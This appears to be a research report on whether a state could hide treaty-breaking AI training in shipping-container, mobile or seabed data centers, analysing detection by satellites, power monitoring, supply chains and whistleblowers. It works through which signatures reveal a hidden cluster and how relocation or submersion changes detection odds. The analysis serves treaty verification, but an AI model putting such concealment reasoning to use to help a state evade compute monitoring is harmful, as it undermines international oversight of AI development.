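# Containerized, Mobile and Seaborne Data Centers as a Way to Hide AI Computing

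## What a cheating state would have to hide

A data center houses networked computers along with their power supply and cooling. Companies train and run large AI models in data centers full of specialized chips. Nearly all of these data centers are on land, in buildings the size of warehouses or larger. Engineers have also put computers in shipping containers, on barges and in sealed vessels on the seabed, and companies have drawn up plans to put them on ships.

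If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Many of the known ways of getting that evidence rely on data centers being in fixed buildings, so a state bent on cheating might use data centers that move, float or lie underwater instead. How well that would work depends on how much computing the state needs to hide and what it means by hiding.

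### What an agreement would forbid

No agreement limiting AI training is in force, and the nearest things to one are talks and appeals. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would open a dialogue on the subject by November. After their presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

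The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers consider superhuman AI a likely cause of human extinction, has published a worked example of a cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example that states might approach in stages.

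The draft limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold for the ban is well below the size of the runs behind the strongest current models. By 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

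Scher and colleagues base their proposed treaty on chips because satellites can't count arithmetic operations. They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A state would have to keep every cluster above 16 H100e in a declared facility open to monitoring. It would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of the chips, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory, aimed at training spread over many small sites.

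Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would exceed the threshold by accident. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a state would break the treaty as soon as it had an unregistered cluster of 17, even if the chips sat idle. It would have to hide the hardware and, once the chips were running, their power use and heat.

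Hiding is itself an offense under the draft treaty, because each party promises not to use deliberate concealment against the others' national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, signals interception and other ways of watching a state without its cooperation. A party that suspects a site can also request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours after the treaty's governing council approves the request.

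### How analysts find a data center that stays put

Fixed-site surveillance is any detection that relies on a facility staying in one place. Epoch AI, a private research group, does a good deal of it with commercial images and public records, and explains the steps in its *Methodology*.

The search usually starts with a tip from a company announcement, news story or social media post. If the tip identifies only a county, analysts look for newly cleared land and then new roofs in free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which are coarse but frequent. They have time to do this because construction is slow. At the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), builders took or expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of capacity after starting construction. Analysts then use sharper commercial images to distinguish a data center from a warehouse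 or factory by its combination of rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They can get more details from permit applications. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the number of buildings and even blueprints.

Cooling equipment is the best clue to size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. In an image with 30 centimeters or less to the pixel, an analyst can count the fans on each unit. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it converts the type of unit and the number and size of its fans into cooling capacity. From there the calculation is short:

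IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × PUE

IT power is the electricity the computers draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total electricity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

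Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity can be as much as twice the model's estimate or as little as half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the analysts had another reference value for IT power, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, though they had tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The analysts judge that 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. The analysts first estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A standard Amazon building can also house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

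As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. When the database launched in November 2025, Epoch AI put the figure at about 15%, because the 13 large American sites it covered held some 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered to customers worldwide. Neither percentage is a detection rate. The group gives priority to large sites, began with the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so a site may be missing only because nobody has added it yet. On the other hand, the owners of the listed sites often announced them and filed for permits, and a cheating state would avoid doing either in public.

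Optical images show what a builder has installed but not whether it is running, which thermal images can help determine. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards distinguishes the working parts of the campus from the dormant ones. The image is limited evidence, because SatVu sells such images and already knew where the site was. The site's owner is a bitcoin miner, and heat is poor evidence of whether machines are mining bitcoin or running AI.

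A cheating state would also have to hide the data center's electricity supply. Scher and colleagues point out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could observe the digging. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminum smelters and other plants that use similar amounts of power, in case someone has converted one into a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. Another state might obtain grid data through espionage or take its own measurements, but such coarse data may reveal only large violations, and a cheating state could put the data center inside a power plant.

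Other methods track the chips, the money and the staff. Customs data can show a surge of chips into a region whose declared facilities do not need them. Inspectors can check sales records from chip makers and server vendors against the register. Technicians, builders and researchers can reveal what they know. None of these methods depends on the facility staying in one place, so putting the chips in a vehicle or ship does little to defeat them. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies, older or locally made chips, and small teams under strict secrecy as likely countermeasures.

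### From megawatts to chips

To judge whether a container or a ship could hold a cluster large enough to matter, we need to know how much power a given amount of computing uses. The largest AI data center by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power, or 0.85 kW per H100e.

The power needed per H100e depends on the chips. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, now draws more power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 MW, but holds only 818,000 H100e, or about 1.27 kW each. Amazon installs its own chips, while the owner of Colossus 2 mainly uses Nvidia's. Actual H100s would also need more than 0.85 kW each. The chip draws 700 watts, and a typical allowance for the rest of the server and the network brings that to about 1.2 kW. The 0.85 kW figure therefore suits a cheater with fairly recent hardware, and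 better chips will lower it. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on more efficient chips partly because such chips would make a data center easier to conceal.

In most cases the ratio is also not an independent measurement, because Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from its power estimate. If it miscounts a row of fans, both figures change in proportion and the ratio still matches the data sheets. Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents (H100e) from 8-bit speed rather than 16-bit speed, but this makes no difference for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits.

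The same kind of arithmetic gives the time needed for an illegal training run. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would take about 11,700 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that time by a cluster's size in H100e gives the time for the cluster. Scher and colleagues assume this speed and call it realistic but optimistic. They also rate how much each detection method would help a foreign verifier, and the table shows two of those ratings beside the power figures.

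| Cluster size (H100e) | IT power at 0.85 kW each | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85 MW | under 3 hours | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 8.5 MW | 1.2 days | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 0.85 MW | 12 days | somewhat useful | no use |
| 100 | 85 kW | 117 days | no use | no use |
| 16 | 14 kW | 2 years | no use | no use |

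The ratings are judgments, not test results, but they are plausible about which clusters would be hard to detect. A cluster of 1,000 H100e draws less than a megawatt, could break the proposed ban in under two weeks and gives a satellite analyst little evidence. Detecting one that small would depend mostly on supply-chain records and whistleblowers, both rated very useful at every size down to 16 H100e.

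A state that wanted to keep up with the frontier would have to hide far more computing power. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. At 0.85 kW each, they would draw more than 2 GW, about 2,500 times the power of a cluster just large enough to break the ban.

### Three aims that "hiding" can mean

A state may want to hide the facility entirely. On land, this means building underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pumping the waste heat into a large body of water. A mobile facility has a further advantage, because repeated imaging, building permits and grid analysis all depend on having a fixed location to check.

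A state may also let others see the facility and rely on them not to recognize it. It could put a data center in the shell of a smelter or in a container stacked among similar ones. It could also use a compute ship, meaning any vessel or barge that carries enough AI chips to matter under an agreement. Such a ship does not need to avoid satellites as long as it passes for a merchant vessel. It could be exposed if its signature does not fit its supposed trade. A signature is the set of observable traces such as heat, exhaust, radio emissions, shape and pattern of movement.

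A state may even let its rivals recognize the facility and rely on their lack of a right to enter it. The MIRI draft could allow this at sea because access to a suspected site depends on the nation where it lies, and a ship on the high seas lies in no nation. The law aboard is that of the flag state, where the ship is registered. On land, the protection is political, because a challenge inspection needs consensus in a council that at first consists of the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of itself. The drawback of relying on law is that rivals know about the chips and can respond with sanctions or, as a last resort under the draft, by seizing them.

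These aims can conflict. Switching off a ship's tracking signal makes the ship harder to find, but also much more suspicious if someone does find it.

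## Data centers in shipping containers, and whether moving them helps

A containerized data center is a set of computers installed in a shipping container, or in a steel module of similar size, with its own power distribution and cooling pipes. Customers buy them mainly for speed, because a factory can build and test the modules while contractors prepare the site. A state hiding AI chips would instead choose containers because they are so common that one more attracts little attention, and because a truck can take one away before anyone inspects it. Both advantages shrink as the facility grows, because the computers are only part of the equipment.

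### Inside the container and beside it

The brochure for Vertiv's *MegaMod HDX*, a prefabricated data center for AI chips, shows a typical layout. Electricity arrives at 400 to 480 volts and passes through battery-backed power supplies, which keep the servers running after a power failure until the generators start. A busway, a rigid conductor with connection points along its length, carries the electricity to the racks. Trays above the racks hold the copper and optical cables that join the servers into one machine.

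A mixture of water and antifreeze flows through metal plates on the chips and picks up their heat. It then flows to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate loop of liquid that runs outdoors. In Vertiv's reference designs, this liquid cooling removes 87% of the heat, and air conditioners inside the hall remove the rest. Large machines with fans stand outdoors. Coolers of up to 3 MW serve the liquid-cooled chips, and chillers of up to 1.6 MW serve the air. If these machines stop, tanks of cold liquid protect the chips for two to five minutes.

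Some manufacturers immerse the servers in coolant instead. DUG's *Nomad 40* is a standard 40-foot container with 12 coolant tanks, each of which can remove 84 kW of heat. The container supports 1 MW and more than 850 H100s, or just under 1.2 kW per chip. But the customer has to supply the electricity and the external cooling.

The best public account of a complete AI facility of this kind comes from the University of Bristol, which put a national supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in a car park. In *Co-design, deployment and operation of a modular data centre* (Alam, Moore and colleagues, 2025), the university and its supplier, HPE, list the parts. The main phase has 5,280 Nvidia superchips, each with one AI chip of the H100's generation, so it holds about 5,280 H100e. HPE's equipment has a facility power of 4.59 MW and consists of ten modules:

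- one hall for the liquid-cooled AI computers
- one air-cooled module for storage, networking and management
- one power module with batteries and a diesel generator
- two outdoor coolers of about 2 MW each
- one chiller
- three pump modules
- one store for spare parts and tools

Only two of the ten containers hold computers. The university also had to supply a concrete slab, a fence, a water treatment plant and a switch house with transformers to bring in power from the grid. The diesel generator cannot replace the grid because it supports only the critical systems, not the AI chips.

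### From Blackbox to the AI pod

Engineers have known for 20 years that a data center in a shipping container depends on the site around it. In October 2006, Sun Microsystems unveiled Project Blackbox, which held up to 250 servers in a 20-foot container. Air circulated inside in a closed loop and passed through a water-cooled heat exchanger after each rack. According to Scientific American's *Data Center in a Box*, the owner had to provide a 600-amp power supply, a fast network connection, 60 gallons of water a minute and a chiller. The first customer was the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Woods's *Computing center in a box* describes how a crane there lifted the 10.6-ton container off a truck and onto a concrete pad, where staff connected it to power, water and network cables.

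Google had built a container data center earlier but kept it secret. It began work on prototypes in 2003 and in 2005 built a hall for 45 containers, each with up to 1,160 servers and a maximum draw of 250 kW. Google confirmed this only four years later, in a presentation covered by *Google Unveils Its Container Data Center* (Miller, 2009). Perspectives' *Rough Notes* from the same presentation list a usual draw of 222 kW per container, or about 10 MW for all 45, which matches the figure Google stated for the whole facility. The building was in plain view, but the containers stayed secret because they were inside it and Google never moved them.

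James Hamilton, then an engineer at Microsoft, made the clearest early argument for mobility in *An Architecture for Modular Data Centers* (2007), which proposed shipping a thousand or more servers at a time in sealed containers. If taxes or network prices were lower elsewhere, the owner could move the data center there by truck and leave behind only a fenced yard and a central building for power, cooling, networking and security. Nobody would repair anything inside a container, since one with 50 dead servers out of 1,000 would still have 95% of its capacity. After about three years, the container would go back to the manufacturer.

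That maintenance plan worked for web services, in which each server handles separate requests, but it works poorly for AI training, because thousands of chips work in step on one job and a single fault can halt them all. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Common fixes include unplugging an optical transceiver and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fiber. An AI container therefore needs technicians and an aisle for them to work in, and moving it by road is likely to cause more faults of this kind.

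Power per container has risen about sixfold since Google's hall. HPE's AI Mod Pod takes up to 1.5 MW in a 40-foot module, a third of it cooled by air and two-thirds by liquid, according to Computer Weekly's *First HPE datacentre modules set to land at Derbyshire AI site*. HPE sells the cooling and power equipment as separate modules. Carbon3.ai ordered five pods for a former landfill site in Derbyshire and planned to run them on landfill gas. UC Davis' *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes a research group's design for 1.5 MW in two joined 20-foot containers that needs no outside water supply, though heat exchangers still have to pass the heat to the outdoor air.

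Larger figures usually refer to more than one container. Armada, an American startup, quotes up to 1.77 MW for its Leviathan, but describes it as a stack of modules. Its 40-foot Triton is a single container and has only five racks. In August 2026 the company launched Orion, a 10 MW system with 2,880 AI chips in six modules, according to W.Media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut* (2026). Orion is designed to go inside existing structures.

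### Counting the units

We can use these specifications to count the units a larger facility would need. We assume that every computing container runs at HPE's maximum of 1.5 MW and gives off heat in the proportions HPE specifies, and that Vertiv's largest coolers and chillers remove it. A prefabricated power module such as Eaton's *NordicEPOD* supports up to 3.1 MW. A site with no grid connection also needs generators, which several vendors already sold in 2 MW containers when Hamilton wrote. At a PUE of 1.1, the power modules and generators must supply 10% more power than the computers draw.

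| | 1 MW | 50 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e at 0.85 kW each | 1,200 | 59,000 | 1.2 million |
| Computing containers | 1 | 34 | 667 |
| Power modules | 1 | 18 | 355 |
| Outdoor coolers and chillers | 2 | 23 | 432 |
| Generators | 1 | 28 | 550 |
| **All units** | **5** | **103** | **2,004** |

These counts are minimums that exclude spare units, pump modules, transformers and fuel tanks. Using DUG's 1 MW containers would add 16 boxes to one of the larger facilities and 333 to the other. Isambard-AI has roughly two modules per megawatt, the same as the larger facilities in the table, but it uses grid power and its module list includes pumps and a storeroom.

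The equipment also has to be spread out, since coolers need open air and trucks need access. Vertiv estimates that a 1.3 MW hall covering 74 square meters needs a site of 900 square meters, and a 5.2 MW hall covering 478 square meters needs a site of 4,200. Neither site area includes the transformers. At the larger design's ratio of site area to power, 50 MW would need about four hectares and 1,000 MW about 80, with the computer halls occupying roughly a ninth of the ground.

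### What the box hides and what gives it away

A closed container hides the type and number of the chips and any sign of what they are computing. At the smallest sizes, it also hides the fact that there is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how the visible signs change with a facility's size. With 100 H100e, everything fits in a 12-meter container, and the cooling units outside look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. With 1,000, the site needs a chiller like those used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 10,000, it needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. That combination is rare, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

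Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites mostly find sites with more than about 10,000 H100e, but acknowledge that this number rests on one analysis. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e.

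The inconspicuous container in that example belongs to an older generation of hardware. It holds about 100 H100e and draws about 100 kW, whereas DUG's container, which is the same length, holds more than 850 H100s. The two look the same, but the equipment outside DUG's has to remove ten times as much heat. A state could instead spread its chips among 100 kW containers, each cooled by ordinary air conditioners, but it would need 500 of them to reach 50 MW, with network links between them that let the chips train one model.

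At 50 MW in one place, the cooling and power equipment reveals more than the containers do. An analyst would see two dozen large coolers with fans and either a substation or 28 generators with their exhaust stacks and fuel deliveries. Epoch AI uses these features to distinguish data centers from warehouses. A roof over the containers would not help much, because the coolers have to stay in the open air. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also suggest looking for sites that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since AI chips run around the clock, but they doubt that a satellite could tell an AI data center from any other kind.

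### Whether moving helps

Suppose a satellite photographs the site once a day and analysts have a probability p of recognizing it in any one image. If the looks are independent, the chance that they have recognized it after n looks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 5%, the chance of being detected during a 20-day stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Shorter stops reduce that chance, but moving more often leaves less time for computing. If each move takes five days, a facility that runs for 20 days between moves is idle a fifth of the time.

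| Days at each stop | Chance of recognition, p = 1% | Chance of recognition, p = 5% | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 71% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 20% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 8% |

If each satellite image has a 5% chance of being recognized (p = 5%), the cheater can keep the risk at each stop to 10% only by losing most of its computing, and the risk still accumulates from stop to stop. Over a year of 20-day stops, the satellite would take about 292 images of the facility while it operates. Even at p = 1%, the chance of at least one recognition would be 95%, compared with 97% for a facility that never moved. The difference comes from the days on the road, when the equipment is not hidden either.

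Moving the containers therefore does little to prevent them from being recognized, though it can mean that inspectors or aircraft arrive after they have left. That is a problem for anyone who wants to seize or destroy the chips, which requires knowing where they are now. A state that only has to prove a violation can use an old image, and analysts can search satellite archives for earlier images of a site after a tip. Under the MIRI draft treaty, inspectors could arrive within 24 hours of approval, well before a five-day relocation was complete. Political delay in granting that approval would probably help the cheater more than moving the containers would.

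Moving a hidden container site makes much difference only if p is not close to 0 or 1, and nobody has published a measured value of p for such sites. The image classifier's record suggests that p could be close to 1 for an unconcealed site above 10 MW. If so, the analysts would recognize the site within days wherever it went. For a single 100 kW container, p could be close to 0, and in that case the container would be safe enough staying where it is.

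Repeated looks at the same site are also unlikely to be independent. An analyst who mistakes a data center for a cold store on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, so 20 images of an unchanged site may give far fewer than 20 separate chances to detect it. This favors keeping the facility in place, because moving it gives analysts a fresh chance at every stop and adds changes that are easy to notice, such as cranes, convoys and newly occupied slabs.

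Five days is optimistic for anything large. The evidence for fast moves comes from small units. Armada says it helped an ally's defense organization put a Triton into the field in six days. At Bristol, workers craned the modules for Isambard-AI into position and sealed them against water and dust within a couple of days, although wind or rain could have delayed them. The rest of the installation took much longer. HPE delivered the modules in November 2024 and the computers in March 2025, and the university expected its first users that summer. According to Computer Weekly, HPE's pods normally take seven to eight months to assemble and connect.

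Much of that time goes into first installation and testing, and a practiced crew would not have to repeat that work if the chips were already in their racks. But the crew would still have to drain or secure the coolant, disconnect the pipes and power, and clean and reconnect the optical cables. At Bristol's pace of about five modules a day, one crew would take about 20 days just to set down the 103 units of a 50 MW facility. To finish the relocation in five days, the state would need many crews and cranes working at once. To relocate 1,000 MW of capacity, it would have to move about 2,000 units about 15 times a year.

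A state could speed this up by installing slabs, pipes and transformers at several sites in advance. But Alam and colleagues report that bringing more than 4 MW to one car park threatened the schedule of the whole project, and a cheater would face that problem at every stop. The prepared sites would also be fixed, so satellites could find them and keep watching them. The verifier could then monitor a short list of sites, much as treaties on mobile missiles made verification easier by confining launchers to known areas.

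Every move also requires drivers, crane operators and electricians, so a mobile facility needs more accomplices than one that stays in place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as whistleblower programs and staff interviews. They judge that the success of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

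The smallest violations of the draft treaty would finish before a data center needed to move. At half its peak 8-bit speed, one container with 1,200 H100e would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days, about halfway through its first 20-day stop. A 50 MW facility would reach the limit in about five hours and would have a reason to move only during a much larger run. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take that facility one 20-day stop, and 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten stops, or about eight months including the moves.

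### The Scud hunt and the Iraqi trailers

The best-known search for mobile targets on land went badly. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many from truck-mounted launchers. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Their crews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers but had no confirmed kills by the end of the war. Most of the objects they hit, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or things that looked like launchers, according to the US Department of Defense, which cites the US Air Force's official study of the campaign, the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993).

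American satellites detected the heat of missiles as they took off, but the launchers survived because they had usually gone by the time aircraft arrived. SOF News' *Desert Storm* explains that the Iraqis camouflaged the launchers, moved them at night, left quickly after firing and set out sophisticated decoys, and that the launchers' electronic emissions were too faint to reveal their location. Commandos on the ground did better in at least one case, finding nine launchers under a bridge on the highway from Baghdad to Amman.

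The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's missile launches, which fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day in the remaining 33. The US Department of Defense (1996) credits the intensity of the search, though Iraq may have had other reasons to slow down. If the department is right, a search can suppress an activity without finding its source. A mobile data center would likewise lose computing time if fear of discovery made its operators move it more often.

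The comparison with Scud launchers works fairly well for a single container, which a truck can take under a bridge or into a shed, but not for a facility that draws tens of megawatts. A Scud launcher was one vehicle that gave off an intense signal for a few minutes and could then sit cold and silent for days. A 50 MW data center consists of about 100 large units on several hectares and produces some 55 MW of heat for as long as it runs. Shutting it down to hide it would also stop the training. Decoys become more expensive too, because they would have to give off comparable heat to mislead a thermal sensor.

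The searchers' task also differs from that of 1991, when aircrews had to find a vehicle and hit it before it drove off. Inspectors enforcing an agreement could study images for days, using sensors that have improved over 35 years. But in peacetime they could not fly low over a suspect's territory or send commandos to look under its bridges.

American intelligence failed in a different way around the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Before the war, an Iraqi informant known as Curveball had described mobile factories for making biological weapons. Kurdish and American forces then captured two trailers fitted with tanks, pipes and compressors. That May, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency jointly published a paper calling them mobile plants for producing biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for banned weapons, concluded in 2004 that the makers had almost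 certainly designed the equipment to generate hydrogen, which the army used to fill weather balloons.

In this case the analysts had the vehicles in their possession and still misjudged them, partly because they already expected to find such vehicles. Observers who can see only the outside of a container have much less evidence, and a search that covers many sites every day will produce many mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW. If analysts wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each day, they would have 10 to 30 false alarms daily, before counting the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power. Analysts can raise p by flagging sites on weaker evidence, but that also increases false alarms.

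A hidden data center that draws tens of megawatts can be confused with far fewer legitimate sites than a smaller one can. Bitcoin mines are the hardest to rule out, because they often use containers, run day and night and need the same fans and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 MW. An analyst could easily confuse a mine and an AI facility in images. Inspectors who opened a container would have an easier job than those who examined the trailers, because mining machines and AI servers contain different chips.

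## Data centers on the seabed

An underwater data center releases its heat into the sea, so it needs none of the outdoor coolers that expose a large container site on land. Since 2015, engineers have tested this by sealing computers in steel vessels and lowering them to the seabed near a coast. The water also hides the vessels from cameras, but the equipment is hard to repair, and the owner needs ships to install and recover it.

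### How a sealed module works

Each module is a steel cylinder strong enough to withstand the water pressure. Workers install and test the servers on land, then seal the cylinder and fill it with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. The nitrogen keeps out the oxygen and moisture that corrode electronics.

Fans blow the nitrogen through the servers and then through heat exchangers, which pass the heat to seawater. In Microsoft's full-size test module, seawater flowed through radiators on the back of each rack and out into the ocean again, as DataCenterNews Asia Pacific explains. A mathematical model of such a module, *Integrated Thermal and Power Management for Wave-Powered Subsea Data Centers* (2026), shows what limits the cooling. The nitrogen and the seawater each have a heat capacity rate, which is the mass flowing per second multiplied by the heat needed to warm a kilogram by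 one degree. The lower of the two rates sets the limit:

Maximum heat transfer = lower heat capacity rate × (nitrogen temperature − seawater temperature)

Gas carries little heat, so the nitrogen usually limits cooling. Removing 240 kW with a 10°C rise in coolant temperature would take about 20 cubic meters of nitrogen per second flowing through the servers, but only six liters of seawater per second. A 2 MW module would need about eight times these flows, so a module full of AI chips would probably need liquid cooling inside.

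Subsea Cloud, an American company, proposes filling the module with a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid cools the servers and counteracts the water pressure outside, so the walls can be thinner. The company advertises about 1 MW in a 20-foot container, but Teague and colleagues could not independently verify that any of its modules are operating.

A cable from shore supplies a seabed data center with electricity and a fiber-optic connection. At Microsoft's Scottish site, a remotely operated vehicle fetched the cable from the seafloor, and the crew connected it and switched on the computers before lowering the module, according to Port Technology's *Microsoft Tests Underwater Data Centre*. Once the module is on the seabed, nobody can repair anything inside until a vessel raises the whole module. If a server fails, the operator leaves it switched off and moves its work to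 other servers.

### Microsoft's Project Natick

The idea for Project Natick came from a 2013 paper by a Microsoft employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. In August 2015, Microsoft placed its first vessel, the Leona Philpot, 11 meters deep and about a kilometer off the California coast. The vessel measured about 3 by 2 meters and held one rack with the computing power of 300 desktop PCs. Microsoft reported that staff controlled it from the company's headquarters and a diver checked it once a month. The vessel stayed underwater for 105 days and had a PUE of 1.07.

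In phase two, Microsoft tested a full-size module, the Northern Isles, built by the French shipbuilder Naval Group. It was 12.2 meters long, about the size of a 40-foot shipping container, and held 12 racks with 864 servers. In June 2018 a crew lowered it 36 meters (117 feet) to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, where it drew 240 kW from the local grid. Microsoft had designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance but raised it in July 2020. Lowering and raising it each took a full day and required unusually calm seas and a barge with winches.

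The main result was that servers on the seabed failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. News reports differ on the number of servers and failures. Microsoft gives 864 servers but describes the number of failures only as "a handful". ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures among 864 servers, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reports eight among 855. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports six among 855 in just over 25 months, compared with eight among 135 on land.

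The number of underwater failures was almost certainly six, because that figure fits Microsoft's ratio. Six failures among the 855 underwater servers is 0.70%, and eight among the 135 on land is 5.9%, or 8.4 times as high. If eight underwater servers had failed, the land rate would have been only 6.3 times as high. The reports of eight underwater failures probably used the figure for the land control group by mistake.

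The difference between 855 and 864 servers remains unexplained, though it hardly changes the failure rate. Microsoft's publication list for the project has no engineering paper on phase two that might explain it. The list contains a 2017 magazine article by two of the engineers, published before the module was in the water, and the Wall Street Journal's *Could Underwater Data Centers Make Cloud Computing Greener?* (2022).

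The ratio is also imprecise because it rests on only 14 failures. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24. The underwater servers very probably did better, but their true advantage could be much smaller or larger than eightfold.

Even an exact figure might not apply to AI servers. The servers in the Northern Isles used ordinary processors and some programmable chips, and drew about 280 watts each on average. A server with eight H100s draws nearly 10 kW, about 35 times as much, and exposes its parts to far more heat. Microsoft's engineers suspected that their servers lasted longer because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and nobody was there to bump into them. Neither would prevent memory errors in AI chips, and Teague and colleagues point out that a less corrosive atmosphere does not reduce failures in optical links, which may be the most serious problem in large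 clusters. Even if failures fell eightfold, a training run the size of Meta's for Llama 3 would still stop about once a day.

The servers off Orkney also did work that could continue when one of them failed, unlike AI training. For example, they simulated proteins for COVID-19 research.

In 2024 Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, told Data Center Dynamics that the company was not building underwater data centers anywhere, although Project Natick had worked. Microsoft said it would still use Natick as a research platform. It did not say why it had stopped, but commentators have often blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware.

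### The Chinese projects

The commercial underwater data centers now operating are both in China. HiCloud, a subsidiary of the marine equipment company Highlander, runs them.

HiCloud lowered its first commercial module off the island of Hainan in 2023 and added a second in February 2025. Each holds about 400 servers at a depth of around 35 meters and gets its power from the shore. HiCloud's long-term target is 100 modules, though ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* describes 100 as already in the water. HiCloud has not disclosed which chips it uses, but it plans for the 100 modules to provide 2 exaFLOPS, or 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, in total. If that means 16-bit operations, the finished site would equal only about 2,000 H100e.

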